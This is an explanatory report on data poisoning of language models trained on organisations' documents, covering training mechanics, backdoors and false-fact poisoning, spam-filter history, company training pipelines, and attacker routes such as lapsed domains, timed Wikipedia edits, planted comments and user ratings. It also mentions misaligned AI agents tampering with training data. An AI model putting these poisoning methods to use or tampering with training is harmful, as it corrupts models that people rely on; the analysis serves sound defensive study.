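# Data poisoning through continual learning from an organisation's documents

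## What does it mean for a model to learn from an organisation's documents, and what is data poisoning?

A language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) based on the text so far, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Chatbots, coding assistants and companies' internal question-answering tools run on language models. Developers first train a model on a very large general collection of text, much of it from the public web. Some organisations then train such a model further on their knowledge base, the documents they keep for their own use, such as wikis, shared drives, manuals and support tickets. They hope the model will learn product names, procedures and house style that the public web does not contain.

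In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training data to make the trained model behave as they want. This becomes a concern for an organisation's own models when people it has no reason to trust can add or edit the documents used for training.

### Weights, and how text changes them

A model consists mostly of numbers called weights, and a large model has billions of them. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes a weight as the strength of a connection, which controls how much the activity of one small unit in the network influences another. The weights start out random. Nobody types facts into them, and no single weight holds a sentence or a date.

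To train a model on text, software gives it the start of a passage and checks the probability p that the model assigned to the token that actually came next. The software then computes a measure of error called the loss, equal to −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows as p falls. For each weight, it works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and adjusts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this over millions or billions of passages.

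Suppose a manual contains the sentence "The warehouse closes at six". Before training, the model might give "six" a probability of 5% after the first four words, a loss of about 3.0. After training on enough passages that give the same closing time, the probability might be 60% and the loss about 0.5. (These figures are only illustrative.) The loss measures agreement with the text, and training never checks when the warehouse closes, so a false sentence changes the weights in the same way as a true one. This holds whether the sentence is an honest mistake, such as an out-of-date closing time, or was planted deliberately, though only the second is data poisoning.

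A model stores what it learns from every passage in the same weights, so learning something new can damage what it learned before. Researchers call the severe form catastrophic forgetting, and Transformer lists mixing old data with new as one of several workarounds. Forgetting can also work against an attacker, because later training on clean text may erase the effect of poisoned text. The persistence of a poisoned behaviour is how far it survives later training on clean data.

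Developers normally freeze a model's weights once they release it. Telling a chatbot that it was wrong does not change the weights, and a product that seems to remember its users stores notes in a separate database. Changing the model itself takes an update cycle, in which an organisation collects data, then trains, tests and releases a new version. Each training run uses a snapshot, a fixed copy of the documents. If somebody corrects the warehouse page the day after the snapshot, the model still learns the old closing time and may retain it until a later cycle trains it out.

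Continual learning means changing the weights repeatedly in this way, after the first training, as new data arrives. Researchers also use the phrase for a more ambitious goal, a model that accumulates knowledge as a person does without losing what it had, which Transformer reports as an unsolved problem. Poisoning is possible without a solution, because ordinary retraining every few months gives an attacker repeated chances to poison the model.

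### Three kinds of further training

Continued pre-training is the most direct way to put documents into a model. It trains an existing model further to predict the next token of plain documents, as in the warehouse example. A wiki page can be used almost unchanged.

Fine-tuning uses examples of a task, usually pairs of a prompt and the desired answer. Documents rarely come in that form, so somebody has to convert them. Old support tickets are easy to convert because the customer's question and the agent's reply already make a pair. For a manual, staff might write the questions or have another model generate them. An attacker who edits the manual therefore controls the training examples only indirectly, and the conversion may drop or reword the planted sentence.

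Fine-tuning every weight of a large model is expensive, so many developers train a low-rank adapter instead. They leave the original weights fixed and train a small add-on whose output the software adds to theirs. If a layer of the model is a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million of them. An adapter of rank 8 replaces that adjustment with the product of two thin tables, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, which together hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Transformer compares adapters to sticky notes in a cookbook, which are good for small modifications but can't turn it into a motorcycle repair manual. Adapters also work for continued pre-training. A defender can recover the original model by removing the adapter, but while it is in place, any behaviour it learned from poisoned data affects the model's output just as other learned behaviour does.

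In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers rather than being given the wanted ones. A scoring procedure gives each answer a number, the reward, and training shifts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In the best-known version, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward. An organisation's documents play an indirect part, perhaps as the source of the questions or as the reference for marking the answers. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, includes this stage of training among those that poisoned data could affect, because developers may gather the human judgements from large numbers of people.

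### Retrieval leaves the weights alone

Many tools that appear to have learned an organisation's documents use retrieval and have not been trained on them. When an employee asks what time the warehouse closes, a search system finds the relevant page in the knowledge base and puts its text into the prompt with the question. The model then answers from that text. Vassilev and colleagues note that this lets an organisation change the information the system uses without retraining the model.

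Retrieval and training differ in practice when a document turns out to be wrong. With retrieval, staff correct or delete the page, and the next answer reflects the change once the search index updates. If the model has already trained on the page, deleting it does not undo the changes to the model's weights. Retrieval can also show which page an answer came from. This can't be read from the weights, so tracing a bad answer back to a training document depends on provenance, the record of who wrote or changed the document, when, and how it reached the training set.

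A malicious page can do harm whether a model trains on it or reads it while running, and the same wiki may supply pages for both. Vassilev and colleagues use "data poisoning" for attacks where the attacker controls part of the training data, and they treat control of the documents a finished model reads as a separate kind of attack. They also distinguish data poisoning from model poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the weights or the training process directly, for instance by publishing a doctored model for others to build on.

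### What a poisoner might want

The crudest aim is general damage. For example, a prankster might fill a company wiki with scrambled recipes until the model trained on it gives muddled answers about everything. Vassilev and colleagues call this availability poisoning, and observe that routine performance measurements usually reveal it because the model gets worse on all kinds of tasks.

A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. A harmless example would be a library's help assistant that answers normally but replies in rhyme whenever a question mentions one particular flower. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes text triggers that range from single tokens to whole sentences and even writing styles. Backdoors are designed to leave ordinary performance intact. *Poisoning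 Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) notes that typical evaluations can fail to detect them because the behaviour shows only under very specific conditions.

The last aim, called false-fact poisoning, is to make a model favour a false statement over a true one without a trigger. In a harmless example, several planted pages give the staff canteen's opening time as noon when it is eleven, and the model then tells everyone noon. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) studied this aim under continued pre-training and found that plausible misinformation could overwrite specific facts without degrading overall performance. False-fact poisoning is less hidden than a backdoor because anyone who asks about the canteen gets the false answer, but a general test of the model's abilities will not include that question.

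### The spam filters of 2004

People worried about this kind of attack on email filters long before language models. The spam filters that became popular after 2002 learned from their users' own mail. Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006) describe how such a filter calculates the chance that a message is spam from the probability of each of its words appearing in spam, which it learns in training. If a user receives as much spam as legitimate mail, and "invoice" appears in 5% of the spam and 20% of the rest, the word alone suggests a 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20) = 20% chance of spam. If spammers then use the word until it appears in 60% of the spam that the user trains the filter on, the figure rises to 75%, and real invoices become more likely to be marked as spam. Boing Boing (2004) described a targeted version in which a spammer picks one word and puts it in his messages so that the recipients' filters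 learn to associate it with spam.

John Graham-Cumming, from the project behind the spam filter POPFile, presented two attacks on the filter at a conference at MIT in 2004. He describes both in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006). The first added random words to a spam message and failed, with only 0.04% of the altered messages getting through. The second found a small set of words that would get a spam message past the filter, but it was impractical because it required sending 10,000 messages to a single user and using a hidden image to track which ones arrived. Blocking remote images stopped it. Both attacks tried to get a message past the filter rather than corrupt what the filter had learned, although histories of poisoning often include the talk.

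Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004), in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, set out to poison a spam filter. They added common English words to the spam in a standard test collection, trained a filter on it, and measured precision, the share of messages marked as spam that really were spam. Precision fell from 85% to 67% in one configuration and from 94% to 84% in another. They acknowledged that outside the laboratory all the biggest spammers would have to cooperate, and that a filter that had already seen plenty of clean mail would change only slowly. Vassilev and colleagues date the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms, but on this evidence the spam researchers carried one out two years earlier.

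*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, a later paper by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, describes the spam case closest to an organisation retraining on its own documents. In it, an organisation filters everybody's mail with one program and retrains it periodically, say weekly, on all the mail received. About 100 attack messages in a training set of 10,000 made the filter useless. That 1% somewhat understates the size of the attack, because the messages were very long. When they made up 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many tokens as all the original mail.

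Graham-Cumming noticed that opinions on whether poisoning mattered in practice followed commercial interest. Companies selling other kinds of filter claimed that poisoning worked, while those whose filters learned from mail thought it had little effect. He tested a filter that retrained itself on every message, and found that it took 341,700 extra messages to get 101 of 3,417 spams delivered. He concluded that poisoning was real, "but either impractical or defeatable".

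### What would make the attack practical

His verdict shows that a successful demonstration does not make an attack practical, because the attack can work as described and still not be worth carrying out. Data poisoning through an organisation's documents is practical only if six conditions all hold.

1. The attacker can place text in a source that the organisation collects from. This might mean an account on the wiki, a support ticket, or a public web page that the organisation scrapes.
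2. The organisation selects that text for training. A team may collect a whole drive and then discard duplicates, old versions and entire folders, or take its snapshot before the planted page appears.
3. The model learns the intended behaviour from it. Researchers usually express this as the attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the poisoned model does what the attacker wanted.
4. The effect survives later training. That includes any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow continued pre-training within the same update cycle, as well as the cycles after it.
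5. Tests before release miss it. A backdoor has an obvious advantage here and general damage an obvious handicap.
6. The attack gains something that easier attacks do not. Somebody who can edit the canteen page may get the same wrong answer out of a retrieval system that afternoon, with no need to wait for a training run.

Published attacks tend to start partway down this list. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* assumes an attacker who can modify a fixed number of training examples in any way, and *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* includes access to the training set in its description of poisoning. These assumptions are reasonable for studying what a model will learn, but a high attack success rate under them doesn't show whether an edit to a wiki would have reached the training run. Nelson and colleagues were more careful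 than most on this point. They let their attacker write the body of an email but not its header, had every attack message enter training labelled as spam, and discussed how such mail might get into the training set. Their experiments still assumed that it would get in, which they called the contamination assumption.

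## Which organisations retrain models on their own documents, and how?

A planted wiki page can change a model's weights only if the organisation trains a model on its wiki, and at the end of 2026 most organisations probably do not. According to *Own Your Intelligence*, an AI Central article on business uses of AI, companies usually rent a general-purpose model from a large developer and combine it with retrieval or a round of light fine-tuning. The article gives no figures and groups retrieval with fine-tuning, although only fine-tuning changes weights, so it does not establish how many companies train models on their documents.

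Large-scale training demands more of a company than retrieval does. According to AI Central, it takes computing power, clean internal data and a willingness to treat AI as a long-term investment, and most companies lack at least one of these. Smaller jobs are easier, and Transformer notes that Google's Vertex AI platform lets customers fit low-rank adapters to its Gemini models. Companies that have described larger efforts tend to have a big private archive, or specialised knowledge that public text covers badly.

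### C3 AI

C3 AI sells business software built around a proprietary Type System, which does not appear in public training data. Lorica (2026), in *What I learned from companies training their own models*, reports that retrieval alone gave an 11% pass rate on the company's internal coding test. Adding agents and tools to work through problems in several steps raised the pass rate of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) to around 60%, but a response then took roughly two minutes.

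C3 AI has trained five generations of its own models, switching to stronger open models as starting points when they became available. The resulting model, Narwhal, handles coding, documentation and customer support specific to C3's products, while the wider platform can use other companies' models.

The 11% is C3's own figure, from a blog post explaining why it trains models, and it comes from a hard task, since writing code for an unfamiliar system takes more than finding the right page. Retrieval should do much better on simple factual questions, such as what time the canteen opens, and a company whose documents mostly answer questions like that has less reason to train a model on them.

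### Thomson Reuters

Thomson Reuters owns the legal research service Westlaw and the news agency Reuters. Lorica reports that Thomson Reuters first tried commercial models and low-rank adapters, and found that its models improved at the targeted tasks while other abilities got worse. The company then built a model called Thomson, which went into production in August 2026.

*Thomson*, the company's technical report, describes how Chen, Parker and colleagues made the model. They started from Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model, which means that its developer publishes the weights for others to download and modify. They first changed how the model handles politically contested topics. They then continued its pre-training on 200 billion tokens, which they and a partner company, DatologyAI, selected from a pool of more than 19 trillion, or about 1% of the pool.

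Software converted each source into a standard format, removed exact duplicates from sources where duplication was a problem, and capped documents at 256,000 tokens. It also removed text that overlapped with the tests the team would later use. Filters then discarded documents that were too short, repetitive or badly formatted, and the team gave extra weight to documents resembling the work the model would do. These steps selected documents for quality and usefulness, not for factual accuracy.

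Thomson Reuters has also used only part of its own archive, with less than 10% of its content going into continued pre-training so far, according to Kardos-Nyheim (2026) in *How we built Thomson*. The archive includes contracts, regulatory filings and court opinions, much of it written by people outside the company, but on these figures any given document has probably not been used in training.

The 200 billion tokens had three roughly equal parts:

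- documents from the company's archive
- synthetic text, which a model generated by rewriting documents from that archive
- general text, code and mathematics, to limit forgetting

In one example of the rewriting, a court opinion becomes a short lesson with a summary of the legal issues and a set of questions and answers. A document's content can therefore enter training twice, once in its original wording and once in a form closer to the questions people will ask the model. The rewriting might drop a planted sentence, but it might also repeat the sentence in a form that the model learns more easily.

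After continued pre-training, Chen and colleagues merged the new model with the version from just before it. If w₀ is a weight before this training and w₁ the same weight afterwards, the merged weight is

w = w₀ + α(w₁ − w₀)

where α is between 0 and 1. With α at 0.3, to take an illustrative value, a weight that training had moved by 0.010 ends up only 0.003 from where it started. They needed the merge because continued pre-training had eroded abilities the model gained in its earlier fine-tuning. Heavy training followed by a small α gave better results than gentler training, both on legal tasks and on general ability.

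Merging shrinks the weight changes caused by a planted document along with all the others. The planted behaviour may not shrink in proportion, because a model's answers do not depend linearly on its weights. Thomson kept enough of its legal training after the merge to beat a version that had skipped continued pre-training.

The model then went through direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question so that the better answer becomes more likely and the worse one less likely. Reinforcement learning came last and included long research tasks in which the model used search tools. Chen and colleagues left out a separate round of supervised fine-tuning because it tends to make a model forget. A behaviour planted through Thomson's documents would therefore have to survive a merge and two more kinds of training before the model's first release.

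The final training run for the larger version of Thomson took three weeks and cost less than $450,000 in computing. But Thomson Reuters spent about $40 million on people and computing over two years, SiliconANGLE reported, and Lorica puts the core team at roughly 30 scientists and engineers. Most of the $40 million went on research and infrastructure that the company can reuse, so a second version should be far cheaper.

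Thomson was built for CoCounsel, the company's assistant for lawyers, but handles only about 5 to 10% of its inference (the computing done to answer requests). CoCounsel also uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Thomson is mainly used to review documents in bulk, such as the contracts that lawyers check before a merger. LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Launches Thomson, Its Own Proprietary LLM* (2026) describes it as the default model for the Tabular Analysis feature, though administrators can switch to another. A fault in Thomson would currently leave most of CoCounsel's traffic unaffected, but Joel Hron, who leads the company's AI work, told LawNext that he expects Thomson's share to grow.

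### Cisco, Reddit and Mistral's customers

Lorica describes several companies that train models in a similar way. Cisco, for example, continued the pre-training of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, on billions of tokens of cybersecurity text, and is putting the resulting model into its security products. The literature of a whole field is a wider target for poisoning than one company's knowledge base, because anyone who writes about security might contribute to it.

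Reddit wanted a model that captured how its communities behave and how moderators judge posts. It used Amazon's Nova Forge, a service that supplies partly trained models and manages the computing, so it did not have to build what Thomson Reuters built. Reddit reports that its moderation misses fewer threats with the model, and that the model does work that used to require several models. The public writes most of Reddit's content, so any training on posts would use text from people the company has no particular reason to trust.

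Mistral, a French AI developer, sells a training platform called Forge. It covers every stage from pre-training to reinforcement learning on a customer's own data, and can also generate synthetic training text. Forge's partners include the chip-equipment maker ASML, the telecoms company Ericsson, the European Space Agency and two Singaporean government science agencies, according to AI Central. AI Central also describes a hedge fund whose in-house programming languages were too specialised for retrieval. Futurum, a technology analyst firm, concluded that Forge serves a real but narrow market.

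Who the customers are matters more than how many there are. A chip-equipment maker or a defence laboratory is a more attractive target than a typical office, so an attacker might try to poison its model even with a low chance of success.

Forge also lets software agents start and schedule training jobs and generate data for them. Mistral has tested its own coding agent running training experiments without supervision. If customers work this way, they could update their models more often and check each update less closely.

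### Microsoft 365 Copilot Tuning, from file to model

Microsoft 365 Copilot Tuning is an example closer to ordinary office work. It trained models on files that staff kept in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared documents, and required no programming. *Introducing Microsoft 365 Copilot Tuning* (Chandra, 2025) announced it in May 2025, with the consultancy Ernst & Young, the law firm McCarthy Tétrault and the farm cooperative Land O'Lakes as pilot customers. Microsoft paused it in August 2026, before general release.

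An organisation needed at least 5,000 Copilot licences to tune a model. Microsoft turned the feature on by default for organisations that qualified. Everyone with a licence could then train a model on company files, unless an administrator restricted the feature to named people or groups or turned it off.

The person tuning the model selected SharePoint content, and the system trained on nothing else, so a planted page in an unselected folder could not affect the weights. This leaves the model much less exposed than collecting a whole drive would, but the protection depends on the person knowing what is in the folders they pick.

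The system copied the selected files into a separate store within the organisation's own Microsoft 365 environment and trained from this snapshot. The snapshot recorded who had permission to see each file when it was copied. Microsoft kept it for as long as the resulting agent (a version of Copilot set up for one task) stayed active, up to two years.

Chandra describes the collection and processing of files as "eyes-off", meaning that nobody has access to their contents during either step. The same post describes a method by which experts can clean an entire dataset while labelling less than 10% of it. This seems to conflict with the eyes-off claim, since an expert presumably has to read what they label, but the rest of the dataset needs no labelling. Microsoft's staff have no access to the files by default, and a customer has to approve any exception. These arrangements protect confidentiality,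 but they also mean that a planted passage could reach the model without anyone at Microsoft or the customer reading it during preparation.

**Training and testing.** According to Microsoft, the system converted the files to plain text with one statement per line. It then used supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or both, depending on the task. The organisation set the criteria for judging the output, and the results determined whether the new model was ready to publish.

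Data-loss prevention rules, which stop people from sharing sensitive material (for example, by blocking an email that contains card numbers), did not automatically apply to the training snapshot. Neither did retention rules, which set how long an organisation keeps a file. This matters mainly for privacy, but it also means that a file could remain in the snapshot after a retention rule had removed it from SharePoint.

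When a source file changed, the snapshot and the model stayed the same until somebody retrained the agent, even if the change corrected a false page. Microsoft also required the customer to retrain the model if a person whose data had gone into training made a valid deletion request under data-protection law.

The phrase "No rollback occurs" in the administrator guide refers to changes in who may tune, though it is easy to misread as referring to model versions. When an administrator withdraws permission to tune, existing agents stay as they are. The guide is inconsistent about what happens when an administrator disables tuning altogether. According to one passage, tuned agents stop until tuning resumes, but according to several others they remain available. Blocking or deleting a suspect agent directly is a more certain way to stop it. Deleting it removes both the model and the snapshot,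 so anyone who wanted to find out which file caused the trouble would need to keep a copy first.

According to a customer notice republished in itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, when Microsoft paused tuning, it discarded any run still unfinished on 20 August 2026 but left existing tuned models running. It planned to bring tuning back in a different product, Copilot Studio, with a preview from September and general release from December. During the pause, customers with an affected agent could not correct its model by tuning again, so the old snapshot in effect remained in use for as long as they kept using the agent.

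### Products that "learn" in other ways

Companies use words such as "tuning" and "learning" for products that do not change a model's weights. Copilot Tuning had three options, and only one, model tuning, involved training. In context tuning, a user described the agent's task and supplied examples. Tool tuning connected the agent to other software. A false document used as an example in context tuning might still mislead the agent, but deleting the example would fix this.

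Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, offers ways to improve AI systems with and without retraining models. *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models* (Dotson, 2026) describes Foundry's "learning loops", in which a company measures how its agents perform, experts rate and comment on records of the agents' work, and developers test changes against those results. Each improvement becomes the baseline for the next. A company can repeat this loop many times by editing only instructions and settings, without any training. Foundry separately offers reinforcement learning on an organisation's data for some models, which changes their weights.

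Devotion AI Labs, which introduced its founding team in December 2026, is harder to classify. Its product learns how an organisation works and uses this to rewrite prompts before they reach a frontier model, whose weights never change. Small models do the rewriting, and Devotion told Tech.eu that it continually retrains them on the organisation's workflows and its experts' corrections. Poisoned material could therefore enter a small model's weights and influence the frontier model through the prompt, and replacing the frontier model would not remove it. Devotion also told Tech.eu that it was in commercial discussions with large European companies, which is not the same as wide use.

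Among these companies, Devotion's claim also comes closest to describing weights that change continuously. Transformer describes Google's Titans research design, in which a small memory module updates its own weights while the system runs and the main model stays frozen. Transformer points out that keeping a released model's weights frozen has a security benefit, because hostile users could easily teach a model to be racist if it learned from every user's feedback. The trained models at Thomson Reuters, C3 AI and Copilot Tuning's customers change in separate rounds, so each version can be tested before release.

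Those rounds do not follow a fixed calendar. C3 AI started new generations as better open models appeared. Kardos-Nyheim says that Thomson Reuters has changed the model underlying Thomson "many times" and will keep doing so. With Copilot Tuning, retraining happened when somebody decided to do it. Thomson's developers took three months to get from their first experiments with Qwen3.5 to a finished model, and Chen and colleagues expect later rounds to go faster. A quarterly cycle is therefore plausible for an organisation that already has a working process.

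### An invented firm

The effect of a planted document is easier to judge with numbers. Suppose a firm that makes industrial pumps has a knowledge base of 100,000 documents, including manuals, wiki pages and old support tickets. At an average of 500 tokens each, they total 50 million tokens, one four-thousandth the size of the mixture used to train Thomson. Every quarter, the firm takes a snapshot of all the documents and uses it for continued pre-training of an open-weight model. It spends three weeks on training and testing, then releases the model to its staff.

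One average document is 0.001% of this snapshot, and a thousand documents are 1%. If the firm used Thomson's method, it would add about 50 million tokens of rewritten documents and 50 million of general text. The original document's share of the training data would fall to about 0.0003%, although a rewritten copy could double that.

Computing costs would hardly stop the firm from retraining. Thomson's final run cost at most $2.25 per million tokens, counting only the 200 billion tokens of continued pre-training. At that rate, 50 million tokens would cost about $113. The total would be higher, because the costs of staff time, data preparation and testing do not fall in proportion to the number of documents. Still, a firm that had already paid for those could afford to retrain four times a year.

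The schedule affects which pages the model learns from. The firm takes a snapshot every quarter, or about every 91 days, so a false page that goes up on a random day and stays up for d days, with d less than 91, has a d/91 chance of being in a snapshot. That is about 8% for a page that staff remove after a week and 33% for one that stays up for a month. A page that stays up for a whole quarter is certain to be in a snapshot.

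The schedule also determines how long an error lasts. Suppose staff correct the page the day after the snapshot. On day 21 the firm still releases a model trained on the false version, and it replaces that model on day 112, when the next quarter's model is ready. The model may therefore repeat the error for 91 days, even though the wiki is already correct.

What happens on day 112 depends on which model the new training started from. If the firm goes back to the original open-weight model each quarter, nothing carries over from the old snapshot, and a false page matters only if it is still in the knowledge base. If the firm continues from last quarter's model, the weights may still carry the effects of a page that staff deleted months ago. Thomson Reuters has started afresh when changing its underlying model, while Chen and colleagues describe later generations building increasingly on the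 company's own earlier versions.

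## Who could get a document into the training data?

The pump manufacturer trains on its whole knowledge base, so anyone who can add or change a document in it can influence what the model learns. That includes staff, customers who write to the support desk, suppliers who send manuals, and any software that writes to the wiki.

Researchers have mostly assumed that an attacker can get documents into the training data, rather than studying that access. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts attackers by what they can do: add samples to the training data, edit the weights, publish a doctored adapter for others to download, or upload data to a fine-tuning service. It reports that researchers most often assume an attacker who can add samples. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley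 and colleagues, 2025) points out that many papers also assume the attacker knows how the victim will train the model and can try out the attack beforehand.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) assumes an attacker who knows nothing about the model, the clean data or the training settings, but who can place documents amounting to 0.1% of the training text. Of the pump manufacturer's 50 million tokens, that would be 50,000, or about 100 average documents. The experiments start with the poisoned documents already in the training data, so they don't test whether an attacker could get 100 documents into the snapshot.

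### Employees, stolen accounts and contractors

An employee with edit rights can plant a false page without any further access. *Catastrophic Learning* (2026), a paper on attacks against systems that learn continually, considers a malicious employee and an intruder who has reached the database server. It assumes an attacker may have up to full access to the training data, which is more than most employees have. On a typical wiki, an employee can change only certain pages, colleagues can read the result, and the page history records who made the edit. Someone who can reach the server that holds the training snapshot could alter the snapshot without changing the wiki page, but few people in an organisation have that access.

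An organisation can narrow the group further by training on only some of its documents. Under Copilot Tuning, a malicious employee needed edit rights in one of the folders that a colleague had picked for training. In a firm that trains on everything, edit rights to any page would be enough.

A stolen account gives an outsider the same rights as its owner. Resetting the password shuts the intruder out but leaves their edits in place, and the page history still attributes those edits to the account's owner. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a fictional scenario, set in 2028, in which Chinese intelligence operatives use accounts stolen from engineers at a leading AI company to study how it filters its training data, then put poisoned code in public repositories for the company to collect. In an ordinary firm too, knowing which folders go into training, and on what date, might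 help an attacker more than the right to edit one page.

Contractors could also insert poisoned data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* notes that developers often gather fine-tuning data from outside contractors, and that an attacker might become one. A contractor who writes question-and-answer pairs supplies finished training examples, so their text doesn't need to be converted before the model trains on it.

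The same paper treats poisoning of the public web as practical, but describes the feasibility of attacks on fine-tuning data as "less well studied". This gap is serious for an organisation that trains on its own documents because, as is usual for fine-tuning data, those documents come from staff, contractors and business partners.

### Tickets, emails and supplier manuals

Outsiders can also get text into a knowledge base without breaking in, because organisations keep much of what people send them. For example, a customer could submit text through a support form.

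How much a customer can influence the model through a support ticket depends on the kind of training. In continued pre-training, the model learns to predict the customer's words as well as the reply. In fine-tuning, developers commonly compute the loss on the reply alone, so a false claim in the customer's message has little direct effect unless the support agent repeats it.

If a language model were trained on mailboxes, an outsider could get text into the training data just by sending an email. The spam filter that Nelson and colleagues studied had the same weakness. Organisations have a strong reason to leave mailboxes out, though, because the model might show one employee another's messages.

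A supplier writes its own manual, and the organisation files it because it expects the supplier to know the product best. A dishonest supplier, or an intruder in the supplier's systems, could place a whole document in the organisation's files that staff have little reason to doubt. But the supplier would be easy to identify afterwards and could lose its contract.

These routes exist because of how organisations store text, but knowing about them doesn't help much in estimating how often planted text would reach a training run. Better measurements exist for the public web, where researchers can inspect the datasets that developers train on.

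### Public web pages

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two weaknesses that an attacker could use to make sure poisoned data gets into a dataset gathered from the web.

Outsiders can get content into the training data when a dataset is only a list of web addresses. Publishers of large image collections often release the addresses and captions without the images, to save storage or avoid copyright trouble, and each user downloads the images separately. The images can change between the listing and the download. For example, if the owner of a web domain stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and serve different images from the same addresses.

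Carlini and colleagues found that spending $60 a year on lapsed domains would buy control of at least 0.01% of the roughly 400 million images listed in LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. A newer list, COYO-700M, took nearly a year to compile, and by the day it came out, enough domains had lapsed that someone could buy control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000. To check that people still downloaded the images on such lists, Carlini and colleagues bought some of the lapsed domains and logged the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, and they returned an error message to each.

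The other weakness concerns snapshots taken on a known date. Volunteers usually reverse vandalism on Wikipedia within minutes, but developers train on periodic copies, not the live site. At the time, the English Wikipedia made these copies on the 1st and 20th of each month, working through the articles in a predictable order. An edit made shortly before an article was copied could enter the snapshot and stay there even after a volunteer reversed it on the site.

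Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have altered up to 6.5% of English Wikipedia in this way, measured as a share of articles, not tokens. The estimate combines the error in predicting when each article would be copied with the time volunteers took to reverse bad edits, which was more than an hour in about 32% of cases. They made no edits themselves, and they left out bans and limits on how fast one person can edit, which they said would probably keep a real attacker well below 6.5%. Their estimates for the other languages they examined ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

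Six of the image datasets now come with cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from each file that change if the file does. Carlini and colleagues also added an option to the most popular download tool to check each image against its hash. But three large datasets published after the paper first appeared had no hashes.

Hash checks also reject images with harmless changes. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Changes such as resizing alter the hash, so a user who required a match would have discarded more than 60% of the images that were still available.

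For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested copying the articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back until trusted editors had reviewed recent changes. Wikimedia has since changed its snapshots, apparently for other reasons. Wikimedia Foundation's task record *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026) describes a new export system and the end of the mid-month copy. According to Wikimedia Foundation's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* (2025), the new system was meant to guarantee a level of service. Neither record mentions poisoning or a random order, and the file of current articles still comes from the old system. Dropping the mid-month copy gives an attacker fewer chances, but a regular schedule is still easy to predict.

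Both weaknesses can occur inside an organisation. A firm that keeps a list of suppliers' web pages and downloads them again each quarter may one day download from a domain that has a new owner. An employee who knows the snapshot date can make sure a false wiki page is in the snapshot, even if the page stays up for only a day.

An attacker can add text to a page they don't own if the website lets visitors comment. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a planted comment would end up in training data. To avoid posting anything, they worked with saved pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, and replaced existing comments with poisoned text.

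Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had comments. When software reduced those pages to plain text, 71.9% of the planted comments survived. Filters then removed pages that were badly formatted, not in English or of low quality, and 5.5% got through. The chance for a page picked at random is therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

Most of that loss comes from pages with no comments. Among pages that have comments, the chance is about 4%, which is a better estimate for an attacker who can see which pages take them. Both figures assume that the website accepts the comment and that no moderator deletes it before the crawl. Graf and colleagues tested neither assumption.

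Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's share of the documents in one modern training set, which is 0.067%. But an attacker would have to comment on every suitable page in the crawl to reach 0.13%. The researchers also tried online advertisements, another way to put text on other people's pages, and found that they would not work because the advertisement's text did not appear in the crawl's plain text.

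### Text written by AI agents

In many organisations, AI agents now write meeting notes, draft replies to tickets and update wiki pages, and these texts go into the same knowledge base as those written by staff. An agent that summarises a customer's email may copy a false claim from it into an internal page. The sender doesn't need an account, because the agent uses its own, and the page history lists the agent as the author. Unless the agent also records what it read, there is no record that the claim came from the email.

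This can happen without anyone attacking the agent, since an accurate summary of a false email repeats the falsehood. Banerjee and Aarne also count misaligned AI agents (those pursuing aims their developers did not intend) among those who might tamper with a model's training. A training platform that agents can operate, such as Mistral's Forge, would give a misaligned agent more direct access than a wiki account does.

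### User ratings

Some developers train later versions of a model on users' ratings of its answers, and anyone with an ordinary account can give those ratings. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a user could plant false facts this way. The attacker chose the prompts and rated the answers, but the model wrote every answer. The prompts led the model to give sometimes a true statement and sometimes a false one. The attacker approved the false ones so that training on the ratings would make the model more likely to repeat them when somebody later asked a plain question.

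Their main experiments used Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, and a training method called KTO, which needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each answer. The training set had 2,000 rated answers, 200 from the attacker and the rest from a public collection of ordinary ratings. After training, they gave the model a true and a false statement and recorded which it chose. It chose a false claim about an invented animal 65% of the time, up from 5% before the attack. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%. The model's score on a general-knowledge test hardly changed.

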